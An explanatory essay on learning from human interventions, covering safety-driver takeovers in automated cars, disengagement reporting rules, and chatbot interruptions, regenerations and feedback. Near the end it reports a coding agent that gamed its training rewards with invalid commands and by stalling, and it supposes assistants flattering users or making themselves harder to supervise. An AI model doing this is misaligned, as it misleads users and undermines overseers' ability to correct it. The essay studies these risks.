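Breaks are the simplest remedy. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a clock like Mackworth's while also responding to flashes of light. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in both tasks. But breaks do little when a supervisor has decided to watch television. The Tempe car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes when it crashed, so a half-hour limit would have made no difference.

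Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars about five months before the crash, and it put one back in each car afterward. If two people each watch half the time and their lapses are unrelated, at least one is watching 75% of the time. If the same dull stretch of road bores both, the figure is lower. Uber also installed cameras that alert the second operator when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds.

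With such a camera, a learning algorithm could count only the silences that occur while the supervisor is watching. A silence of that kind would lower the estimated probability of harm to 6%. But monitors make mistakes, as the NTSB found when it investigated two fatal crashes in 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation. Neither driver braked or steered before the crash.

According to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the driver in San Antonio spent four of the last five seconds looking at the car's infotainment screen. He glanced at the road three times, each for 0.4 seconds or less. The glances were too short for him to recognise the stationary car ahead, but each one reset the timer for the driver monitor's next alert. The driver in Philadelphia had probably been using her phone, and was also impaired. When investigators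 tested the same model of car, the monitor classified a driver looking at a phone on top of the steering wheel as looking through the windscreen.

Suppose the delivery robot's monitor always recognises when the supervisor is watching, but 40% of the time when she isn't, it wrongly reports that she is. If she is really watching half the time, a report that she is watching is correct 71% of the time. If she stays silent when the monitor reports that she is watching, the probability of harm falls to 28%, which is lower than 38% but still well above 6%.

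A longer record of a driver's gaze would help. The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, which is much clearer evidence of distraction than any single glance. But even a perfect record of where a driver is looking can't show whether she is daydreaming.

### Discounting silence and planting tests

A designer without a camera could estimate a, the fraction of the time that the supervisor is watching, and put it into the formulas above. Overestimating a makes the robot look safer than it is. If the designer uses 90% and the true figure is 50%, the algorithm will calculate a 16% chance of harm after one silence instead of 38%. The designer also has to know how long the supervisor's lapses last. With the same average attention, the chance of harm after ten silences can be 0.7% or 49%, depending on the length of the lapses.

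Planted test events can help with both. Researchers studying airport baggage screeners added simulated threats to the X-ray images. The delivery robot's software could similarly show its supervisor recordings of harmful crossings as if they were live. If she stops 48% of these crossings, and would stop 95% if she were always watching, she is watching about half the time.

One test in each session also shows which sessions to trust, provided that she is either attentive for the whole session or inattentive throughout. If she stops the planted crossing, she was watching, and each silence in that session can be given full weight as evidence. If she misses it, there is a 95% chance that she wasn't watching, and a single silence lowers the probability of harm only to 49%. If her attention comes and goes within a session, the test only shows whether she was watching in the minutes around it.

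Testing a supervisor's vigilance with planted crossings can change how she supervises. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. If the supervisor comes to think the robot often tries to cross dangerously, she might stop crossings she would otherwise have accepted. Telling her afterwards which crossings were planted might prevent this, and would also give her the kind of feedback that helped Mackworth's participants. But if the tests keep her more alert, her results will overstate how closely she watched in earlier sessions without them.

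## Safety-driver disengagements in automated driving

Companies that test automated cars on public roads usually put a trained *safety driver* behind the wheel. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) explain in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* that Waymo's safety drivers watch the car and its surroundings, without planning the route or steering, and take over if they see a safety problem. In the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its latest rules, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lists three things for a test driver to monitor: the traffic, how the steering and brakes respond, and how the automated system reacts to the road.

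A disengagement happens when the driver or the system switches off automated mode. What it reveals about the driver's preferences depends on the cause:

| Cause | Example | Evidence about the driver's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| System fault | A sensor fails | None, because she has to take over however well the car was driving |
| Imminent danger | The car is about to hit a cyclist | Strong, but almost everyone shares this preference |
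| Precaution | A child is near the kerb, and she doesn't wait to see if the car slows | Some, about how much risk she or her employer accepts |
| Discomfort | The car brakes jerkily | Strong, and specific to her |
| Route or operational need | The car misses a turn | About where she wants to go, not how she wants the car to drive |
| End of test | Her shift is over | None |

A safety driver's preferences are hard to separate from her instructions. If she takes over near every school, she may only be following company policy, whereas the Porsche commuters in Schwager and colleagues' study could intervene whenever they liked.

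Disengagement logs often don't record why the driver took over. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, collected takeovers of production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Navigation problems accounted for 35.8% of them, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. These categories describe what the car was doing, not why the driver objected. A driver might interrupt a lane change because it was dangerous or abrupt, or because she needed the next exit.

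In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to identify automatically what caused each of 2,843 disengagements in road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. Their method searches the recording before a takeover for the first moment when another road user did something unfamiliar to the driving policy, such as a cyclist rushing across a junction. If it finds no such moment, it classifies the takeover as casual and discards it. The method can trace a problem to well before the driver reacted, but it discards objections to familiar situations. If a driver took over every morning because the car passed the same parked lorries too closely, the method might classify all those takeovers as casual.

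According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on 'Full Self-Driving'*, customers who take over from Tesla's driver-assistance system must give a reason by choosing "Preference", "Discomfort", "Navigation" or "Critical", or by recording a voice note. The first two options provide direct evidence about preferences, which few other logs contain. But the prompt stays on the screen until the driver responds, and some drivers say they tap an option at random to get rid of it.

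### LaND: predicting the next disengagement

*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) was an early demonstration that a robot can learn to navigate from disengagements. A small wheeled robot drove along pavements while a person followed with a remote control. The person disengaged it if it hit an obstacle, drove into the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to do so, then steered it back onto the pavement and turned the automated mode back on.

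The dataset covers 17.4 km of pavement and six hours of driving. It has 34,800 data points, one for every half metre, and 1,926 disengagements, or about one every 9 metres. LaND uses it as follows:

1. A neural network learns to take a camera image and a sequence of planned steering actions, and to predict the probability that the robot will be disengaged at each step.
2. While driving, the robot considers thousands of possible sequences and adds up the predicted probabilities for each. A designer can add a penalty for steering away from the destination.
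3. The robot carries out the first action of the sequence with the lowest total, takes a new image and plans again.

Disengagements are rare in most driving data, so Kahn and colleagues had half of the training sequences end in one. They filled the remaining steps of those sequences with random actions, all labelled as disengaged. The network therefore learns to predict that a disengagement will last for the rest of the plan, so earlier ones add more to the plan's total penalty. In an eight-step plan, a disengagement predicted with certainty at step 2 adds 7 to the total, and one at step 8 adds 1.

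On 2.3 km of new pavement, LaND travelled an average of 87.5 metres before a disengagement, compared with 13.4 metres for behavioural cloning and 2.0 metres for an earlier reinforcement learning method. A third of LaND's runs were longer than 50 metres, but no run by either of the other methods was.

The comparison with cloning is a little unfair, because all the methods learned from the same dataset. The cloned policy's training data excluded the last two metres before each disengagement, but still came largely from imperfect robots rather than a skilled person. The reinforcement learning method received a reward of −1 for each disengagement, much as in RLIF. Kahn and colleagues had to rebuild this method without the original code, so its poor result is weak evidence against such penalties.

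The researchers then let LaND drive another 1.3 km, trained it on the data from that drive and tested it on the same stretch. The average distance between disengagements rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres, which corresponds to a drop from about 13 disengagements to 6.

Kahn and colleagues argue that a robot that learns to avoid disengagements will do its task. This worked on the pavement partly because the robot controlled only its steering, so it couldn't avoid disengagements by standing still. The person also had three fixed reasons to disengage it, and avoiding all three is nearly the same task as staying on a pavement. The experiment had no junctions, and Kahn and colleagues set the penalty for steering away from the destination to zero. With a real destination, the robot couldn't have learned which way to turn from disengagements alone.

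### Learning from takeovers on the road

Later methods for cars also learn from how the expert drives after taking over. *TakeAD* (2025) first trains a driving model to imitate the expert, using repeated rounds as DAgger does. It then uses *direct preference optimisation*, which makes a preferred option more probable relative to a rejected one.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, argue that training only on what happens after a takeover teaches a car to react late. Their model, TakeVLA, writes a short explanation before it chooses a driving action. They have no expert action for the model to copy in the one second before each takeover, so they train it to write a warning about the coming problem. The rest of the training links such warnings to more careful driving. Together with reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes, this raised the score on a simulated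 driving test from 84.79 to 89.72 and the average time to collision by about 12%.

The expert in that study was a program that took over if the car went half a second without slowing when the program would have slowed, if a collision was less than a second away, or if the car got stuck after missing a chance to change lanes. Gao and colleagues therefore knew the cause of every takeover and could write a warning that matched it. With human drivers, researchers would have to guess the cause, and a wrong guess would produce a wrong warning.

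Ren and colleagues used 11,162 real takeovers, each with 30 seconds of recording before and after. Because drivers often react late, the researchers copied each correction and shifted the copies to start between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier. They also generated variations on the car's own plans, in case the takeover was unnecessary. A second network scores all these paths. For the six seconds before a takeover, it is trained to score the recorded path lower than the alternatives. If an alternative scores clearly higher, it replaces the recorded path as the example for the car to copy. This happened for about a third of the examples from those six seconds.

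In 587 reconstructed scenes, the original model succeeded 70.87% of the time. Copying the recorded driving raised this to 75.30%, and the new method reached 81.60%. In a separate comparison, the method succeeded 75.25% of the time when it could move corrections by only half a second, 75.93% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds and 81.48% with shifts of up to 2.5 seconds. The gain from longer shifts is consistent with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis.

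The success test mainly checked whether the car hit anything, so it doesn't show whether drivers would have taken over less often, particularly for navigation problems, the largest group in the logs.

### What companies do with takeovers

These papers describe research, some of it using data from cars on the road, but they don't establish that manufacturers train the cars they sell this way. Ren's team includes an employee of the carmaker Changan, and their original model runs in production cars, but they describe sending the improved version to customers as a future possibility. Gao's team includes employees of the carmaker Xiaomi, but all their takeovers were simulated.

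In 2020, Schwall and colleagues at Waymo reported that the company analysed each disengagement in simulation. If this revealed a way to improve the car's behaviour, engineers used the simulation to develop and test software changes, and added the event to a library of scenarios for testing future versions. Takeovers can help engineers find problems in this way without serving as penalties or as examples for the software to copy.

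Tesla's statements are more ambiguous. Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6* (2026), a copy of Tesla's release notes from May, shows that Tesla asks drivers to select a reason after taking over, to help it improve the system. The notes also mention reinforcement learning on hard examples from customers' cars. Electrek infers that the reasons give Tesla a cleaner training signal. That is plausible, but the notes don't link the reasons to the training. Tesla could use them to choose recordings for engineers to review or for training, without penalising the car for a takeover.

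Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety submission for regulatory approval in Europe, describes a neural network that learns to imitate safe, high-quality human driving. A driver's correction might be a suitable example for the network to imitate, but so might any stretch of good manual driving.

The May update also shows drivers how far they have travelled without an intervention, and their longest streak. A driver who is proud of her streak may tolerate a clumsy lane change she would otherwise have stopped. Her decision not to intervene would then be weaker evidence that she was satisfied.

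### Replaying the scene without the takeover

*Counterfactual replay* simulates the same scene without the takeover, to estimate what the car would have done next. Schwall and colleagues describe Waymo's procedure:

1. The simulation starts with the car's position and speed at the disengagement. It runs the software that the car was using at the time, with the recorded sensor data.
2. A check compares the simulated path with the recorded paths of other road users.
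3. If the car would have overlapped with someone, a model of human collision avoidance replaces that person's recorded path. It calculates when they would have reacted, and how they would have braked or swerved.
4. If the two still touch, analysts estimate how severe the collision would have been.

The third step is necessary because other people were responding to what the safety driver did. In Waymo's example, the car starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, so she takes over and returns to the original speed, and the car behind doesn't need to slow. In a replay that uses only recorded paths, that car might run into the back of the slowing automated car, although the driver behind would probably have braked.

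This procedure can remove false collisions, but it can also miss real ones. Suppose a cyclist is about to ride in front of the car. The safety driver takes over, brakes and sounds the horn, and the cyclist stops. Without the horn, she would have ridden into the car's path. But because she stops in the recording, the simulated car drives past without touching her, and the third step never happens.

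Waymo's published results also assume, for simplicity, that human drivers always respond the same way to the same situation. If one in ten following drivers would have been too distracted to brake in time, a model of a typical driver would show no collision. Schwall and colleagues describe their simulations as informative but not definitive.

These assumptions matter more in longer replays. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) keeps other road users on predetermined paths, but limits such predictions to the first second or so after the car's action changes. Other drivers take about a second to notice and react, so their behaviour would hardly have changed by then. Ren and colleagues' tests also keep other traffic on its recorded paths, but in scenes long enough for a car to brake almost to a halt and drive on. Their simulations might therefore include some collisions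 that real drivers would have avoided, and miss others that would have happened.

Zhou and colleagues point out that if simulated traffic reacts to the car, the cyclist who rushed across the junction may no longer do so, and the car then can't practise the situation that led to the takeover. But repeatedly replaying the exact recording can teach the car a response that works only for that cyclist. Their method therefore switches at random between recorded and reactive behaviour during training.

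Even an accurate replay can't settle whether a takeover was justified, because the safety driver may have objected to a near miss.

### Why California dropped the count

In 2014, California began requiring companies with testing permits to file annual reports of their test miles and the location and circumstances of each disengagement. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) covers December 2024 to November 2025 and warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. Nearly half of the test miles in that period were driverless, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing.

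On 28 April 2026 the state adopted new rules that no longer require these reports. The DMV's stated reason is that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", because companies had to report every deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Commenters on the draft rules had also complained about the burden of reporting events unrelated to safety.

The old legal definition of a disengagement was narrower than the DMV's explanation suggests. According to the Assembly's paper, it covered only failures of the technology and cases in which safety required someone to switch off automated mode. Someone still had to decide which takeovers safety required, so a company that counted every precautionary takeover would report more disengagements than one that counted only near misses, even if their cars drove equally well.

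Companies now have to report other events instead:

| Report | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Testing and commercial service |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, and someone has to drive or retrieve it | Testing and commercial service |
| Hard braking | In automated mode, the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | Testing only |
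| Crashes and miles travelled | Crashes in the federal reporting format, and total distance | Testing and commercial service |

The new rules require companies to report disengagements in commercial service, which they never had to do before. This gap in reporting was large, because by September 2025 Waymo was carrying passengers on more than a million trips a month in California.

The reporting rules leave a gap. Suppose a test car fails to yield to a cyclist, and the safety driver takes over and brakes hard. This probably doesn't count as a system failure, because nothing malfunctioned. It isn't a hard-braking event either, because the car was no longer in automated mode. If nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged, the public may never learn of the takeover, although this kind reveals the most about the car's safety.

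There is a good case for making companies publish such events. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV knew about cars blocking traffic only from social media and news reports. San Francisco officials learned of some from emergency calls and believed that many more went unreported. Companies also have reasons to leave out embarrassing details. In 2023 the DMV revoked a permit held by Cruise, a robotaxi company, after claims that it had paused a video of a crash before its car dragged a pedestrian.

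A narrower report could leave out most routine disengagements. In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles with safety drivers around Phoenix, and its simulated replays predicted 29 contacts. Schwall and colleagues found no contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. If that share applies to the same miles, there were over 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. If Waymo had been required to describe only the predicted contacts, the public would have had 29 descriptions to read. An independent body would have to check the simulations, though, because a company could shorten its list by assuming that other drivers always brake in time.

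### A poor count of useful events

Suppose two companies each test their cars for 100,000 miles. The first company's safety drivers take over 200 times, and 2 of those takeovers prevent a collision. The second company's drivers take over 50 times, and 5 of those takeovers prevent a collision. Without safety drivers, the second company's cars would have crashed more than twice as often as the first's, even though they look four times better when judged by the number of takeovers.

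A company with more disengagements may have stricter safety drivers or busier streets. Tesla acknowledges a similar problem in its safety statistics, which can't fully account for how traffic, weather and time of day affect where customers choose to use the system. A public ranking could make comparisons even less reliable, since a company could improve its position by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over.

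Disengagement counts are a better measure of driving quality when the route and the reasons for intervening stay the same. Kahn and colleagues compared their methods by the average distance between disengagements, though they called the measure contentious. They tested every method on the same pavements, with a person intervening for the same three reasons, so a longer distance suggested better driving.

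The first company's 200 takeovers are more useful for training than one might expect from the count. Each comes with a recording of what the car's sensors detected, what the car did and how the driver responded. A precautionary takeover near a school adds one to the total, just as a prevented crash does, but a learning algorithm can use the recording to estimate how much room this driver wants a car to leave around children. The companies' different standards matter less for training because the algorithm doesn't have to rank the companies.

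A system that learns from disengagements needs to know what caused them. If a company penalised its cars for every disengagement, including those at the end of a test, the cars would learn to avoid the depot, because that is where the safety driver switches off automated mode and parks at the end of each shift.

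## Interruptions, regenerated answers and abandoned chats

People also intervene when they use chatbots and AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to do tasks such as editing files or filling in web forms. A user can stop an answer midway, regenerate it, redirect an agent during a task, or leave. These acts take almost no effort, so even a mild preference can prompt one, but so can many things unrelated to the quality of the answer.

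| Signal | Choice set | What it may imply | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping an answer midway | Let it finish, or halt it and keep the text so far | The rest isn't worth waiting for | She already has what she needs; she has noticed a mistake in her own question |
| Regenerating an answer | Keep this answer, or wait for another | She expects another attempt to be better | She wants several ideas; she is checking whether the answer stays the same |
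| Redirecting an agent | Let it carry on, or change its course | The work is going the wrong way | She has changed her mind; she forgot to mention something |
| Leaving the session | Write another message, or don't | She has given up on getting a useful answer | The answer was all she needed; somebody rang the doorbell |

As with the delivery robot, these choice sets are assumptions. For example, a user who has never noticed the regenerate button hasn't decided against pressing it. Under the choice model from the robot example, the text already on the screen is part of both options and cancels out, so stopping an answer is evidence only about the text she hasn't seen.

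Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how often users interrupt an agent for reasons other than a mistake. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sampled 500,000 interruptions of its coding agent, Claude Code. In 32% of cases, users wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users had enough help to continue alone, in 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. These last three groups, 19% of the sample, needn't have involved a mistake by the agent. The true share could be higher, because the largest category includes both the agent's errors and cases where nobody had given it the facts it needed. The reasons are also Claude's interpretation of the logs, not the users' own explanations.

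### What a regeneration compares

A user who regenerates an answer compares one she has read with one that doesn't exist yet. Suppose the first answer is worth 7 points to her, and a new one is equally likely to be worth 3 or 9. The new answer is worth 6 on average, less than the one she has. But if the app keeps both, she can use the new answer when it is worth 9 and go back to the first when it isn't. Regenerating then gives her 8 points on average, so she does it if waiting takes away less than a point.

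An algorithm that labelled the second answer as better would be wrong half the time. The meaning of a regeneration depends partly on the design of the app, because the same user with the same wishes would not press the regenerate button if doing so deleted the first answer.

A real preference pair requires the user to choose between the two answers after seeing both. Copying one into her document after reading both is such a choice. Continuing the conversation after the second answer is weaker evidence, because she may not have bothered to scroll back to the first.

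### Leaving without comment

Suppose 70% of sessions satisfy the user. Of these, 90% end without comment, as do 60% of the rest. Out of 100 sessions, this gives:

| | Ends without comment | User comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Dissatisfied | 18 | 12 | 30 |

Of the 81 users who left silently, 18 were dissatisfied, so silence lowers the chance of dissatisfaction from 30% to 22%. A comment is much stronger evidence and raises it to 63%. A developer who looked only at sessions with comments would conclude that 37% of users were satisfied, while one who treated silence as approval would miss 18 of the 30 dissatisfied users.

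These figures depend on how often dissatisfied users leave quietly. If 90% of them did, the same as satisfied users, silence would be no evidence. If only 30% did, silence would lower the chance of dissatisfaction to 12.5%. The log doesn't contain this rate, so a developer has to survey some of the people who left.

Users often leave a chat without replying to the answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, studied LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. In about two thirds of the conversations, the user asked one question, got one answer and wrote nothing more.

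### Feedback in the conversation itself

Some users do explain what was wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues read 223 of the longer conversations and found explicit feedback in 77 of them. Of the 101 pieces of feedback, 37 were repeated or rephrased requests and only 9 were positive.

They then used a language model to find feedback in the whole collection. On the conversations they had labelled by hand, 58 of the 134 passages it picked out were correct. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 8,400 answers that had apparently drawn praise still beat the original 78% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge. But training on the same number of randomly chosen chats gave a win rate of 75%, so most of the improvement came from training on conversation in general.

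*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for user satisfaction and dissatisfaction in 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats with ChatGPT. It found one or the other in 12.8% of them, and dissatisfaction was about two and a half times as common as satisfaction. This share depends heavily on what counts as feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 messages that followed the first answer.

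Shi and colleagues built training pairs by treating the answer that drew a complaint as the rejected one. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answer, using a summary of what the user seemed to want. The user never saw GPT-4's answer, so although the complaint is real, the preferred answer is a guess at what would have satisfied them.

Training on these pairs raised the score of a small model, Phi 3, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, an automatically judged test of following instructions. For comparison, Phi 3 scored 32.5% when trained on pairs in which GPT-4 wrote both answers and picked the better one, with no user involved. With another model, Qwen 2, the pairs without users did slightly better, at 40.6% against 39.4%. The users' complaints therefore added little to what the models could learn from GPT-4's answers.

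### Is the feedback too noisy?

Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether the content of a complaint helps in training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 requests, either from the request alone or from the request, the first answer and the user's complaint. They then trained two older models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users.

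| Training data from WildChat | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, with the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best results on the short questions but much worse results on the hard ones. This may be because WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely.

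In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the chatbot's answer after a user complained scored higher than its previous answer only 58% of the time, according to a scoring model that was given the complaint. In WildChat, where the chatbots were stronger, the figure was 74%. These results are evidence against a suggestion by Don-Yehiya and colleagues that the answers before and after a user rephrases a request could serve as a preference pair, with the second assumed to be better.

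Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, the team behind the 2024 study, responded to the criticism that user feedback is noisy in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026). They had a language model plant errors in good answers, such as a reversed condition in code. They then asked a large and a small model to improve the 2,000 faulty answers, with or without a simulated user's comment. The large model corrected 86.3% of the errors without a comment and 95.6% with one that explained the solution. The small model corrected 42.7% and 77.9%, respectively.

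In a smaller test, the comment was only that something was wrong, which is roughly the information a user gives by regenerating an answer because of an error. Such comments raised the large model's success rate by 3.4 percentage points and the small model's by 10.3.

The large model resolved 70% of 1,000 complaints from real conversations without seeing them, and 89% when it could see them. This result is less convincing because a model that has read a complaint has an obvious advantage in a test of whether it dealt with that complaint, and because the automatic verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's.

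Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that earlier studies underrated feedback because their automatic judges couldn't recognise the improvement. They looked at real complaints that the large model had resolved only with the user's help. A judge that compared the revisions made with and without that help, but didn't see the complaint, preferred the successful one just 34% of the time. Changes in style seemed to sway it.

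But this can't fully explain the negative findings. When Liu and colleagues gave their scoring model the complaint, the answers written with its help still won only 48% of comparisons against answers written from scratch. The 2026 experiments also tested revising individual answers, not training, so they don't overturn the poor training results on WildBench.

Many complaints apply only to the person who makes them. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't shown that every pasta recipe should be vegan. In the 2026 study, a language model classified 47.9% of real complaints as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. The others could help an assistant adapt to the user who made them, but would mislead an assistant that learned a single set of preferences for everybody.

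### Retries and longer chats as rewards

Chat length can be measured for every conversation, even when the user doesn't write a complaint. On Chai Research's app, people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. For *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained a small model to predict how users would respond to a reply. The chatbot generated four replies each time and sent the one with the highest predicted score.

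They compared three versions of this score over 30 days, each with a separate group of new users. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether she would accept the reply without regenerating it, and the third whether she would do both. The changes below are relative to a chatbot that sent its first draft.

| What the score predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users still active on day 30 |
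|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| No regeneration | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Predicting continuation lengthened conversations the most but brought back the fewest extra users. Avoiding regenerations brought back about twice as many, though it hardly lengthened conversations. A company that chose its chatbot by conversation length alone would have picked the version with the worst retention of the three. The retention figures are each uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points, so the size of the retention gap between the two methods is only approximate.

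Conversation length also depends on things other than the reply. Adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay by 6%. An algorithm that counted every departure against the last reply would sometimes penalize a reply because the server was slow.

The chatbot in these tests used GPT-J, a 2021 model far weaker than current ones, so the size of the gains may differ with newer models. The tests tracked how much people used the app but didn't measure whether the conversations benefited them.

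### Coding assistants that learn from their users

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trains its models on what programmers do with their output. Its Tab model suggests an edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key or ignore by carrying on typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the training with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

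0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the suggestion has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. This is a fairly clear improvement, although it doesn't show that the accepted code was any better.

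A rejection is harder to identify than an acceptance. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar experiment with an open-source coding assistant, in which the software records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. It therefore records a rejection even when the programmer is still reading a long suggestion after 10 seconds.

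Cursor has since applied the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, retrains the model and checks it for regressions. Daily Dose of Data Science dates this account to March 2026.

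In a comparison between versions, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The agent also responded 10.3% faster, which might account for some of the drop in complaints. Like the post about Tab, this is the company's own account and doesn't include sample sizes.

Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. At first, the training discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid tool command. The agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. It was heading toward making far fewer edits, much as the spacecraft avoided stops by never landing. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

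### Does frequent interruption mean bad work?

Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code for around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while people with much more experience interrupted it in about 9%. Treating interruptions as a sign of bad work would therefore make the agent seem to get worse the longer people used it.

A better explanation is that experienced users supervise differently. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. New users let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, but by their 750th session they do so over 40% of the time. Users who approve each action can object by refusing one, so they have less reason to interrupt.

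Suppose the agent goes wrong in 12 turns out of 100. A new user refuses the action at the approval prompt in 7 of them and interrupts in the other 5. An experienced user, who has switched the prompts off, interrupts in 9 and misses 3. Her log contains more interruptions than the new user's, even though she objected to fewer mistakes.

Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input. Anthropic mentions this possibility, which its data can't rule out.

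Other figures from the company fit the simpler reading of interruptions. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Interruptions can therefore become rarer as an agent improves, but also more common as its users gain experience. To measure quality by interruptions, a developer would have to compare similar users on similar tasks with the same approval settings. All these figures are from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have become much more capable since.

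Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, found large differences in how people intervene. Twenty people each completed 20 tasks with an agent that operated websites. Some hardly ever stepped in, some stepped in late and finished the task themselves, and some made short corrections and handed control back. An interruption may therefore be routine for a hands-on user but a sign of serious trouble from someone who rarely interrupts.

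Some participants also didn't mention a preference until they saw the agent go against it. They might ask for toothpaste and name a brand only after the agent had started to choose another. Such a redirection is good evidence of what the user wants, but it does little to show that the agent misread its instructions.

The researchers then trained language models to predict interventions. Their best model was right at 85.3% of steps, the same as always predicting no intervention. Its other scores imply that it caught 8 of the 37 interventions in the test and raised 8 false alarms. The headline improvement of 61 to 63 percentage points compares the trained models with the same models before training, which were right at 18–24% of steps.

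Sixteen people tried an agent that asked for help when such a model predicted an intervention. They rated it 36.8% higher on average than participants had rated the earlier agent. Only four of them had used both agents, so differences between the groups may explain part of the increase. Predicting when a particular person will step in remains difficult, at least from a few hundred recorded tasks.

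### Longer sessions and agreeable answers

Chai's continuation score counts a reply as bad if the user doesn't respond to it. That may be reasonable for a chatbot meant for conversation. For an assistant that people use to get things done, it would count the last answer of every session as bad, including those given to the 70 satisfied users in the earlier example. A user who got a complete recipe would leave and start cooking, while a user whose recipe left out the oven temperature would have to ask for it, so the incomplete recipe would score higher.

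Rewarding an assistant for fewer interruptions and regenerations also risks teaching it to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose a user asks whether her business plan is sound, and it has a serious flaw. She regenerates the answer 30% of the time if the assistant points out the flaw, hoping for better news, but only 5% of the time if it praises the plan. An assistant trained only to reduce regenerations would learn to praise the plan. The user might lose her savings a year later, but the chat log wouldn't include that.

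Some evidence suggests that users reward answers for the wrong reasons. Liu and colleagues found that the requests behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. When they read examples, they saw users praising chatbots for complying with requests that should have been refused. None of these experiments measured whether learning from users made a model more flattering, so that part of the risk is inferred from how the rewards work.

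An agent could also reduce interruptions by making itself harder to supervise. If it finished a long series of edits before the user could read the first one, she would have nothing left to interrupt. Similarly, when the delivery robot crosses behind the parked van, the supervisor doesn't stop it because the van blocks the view.

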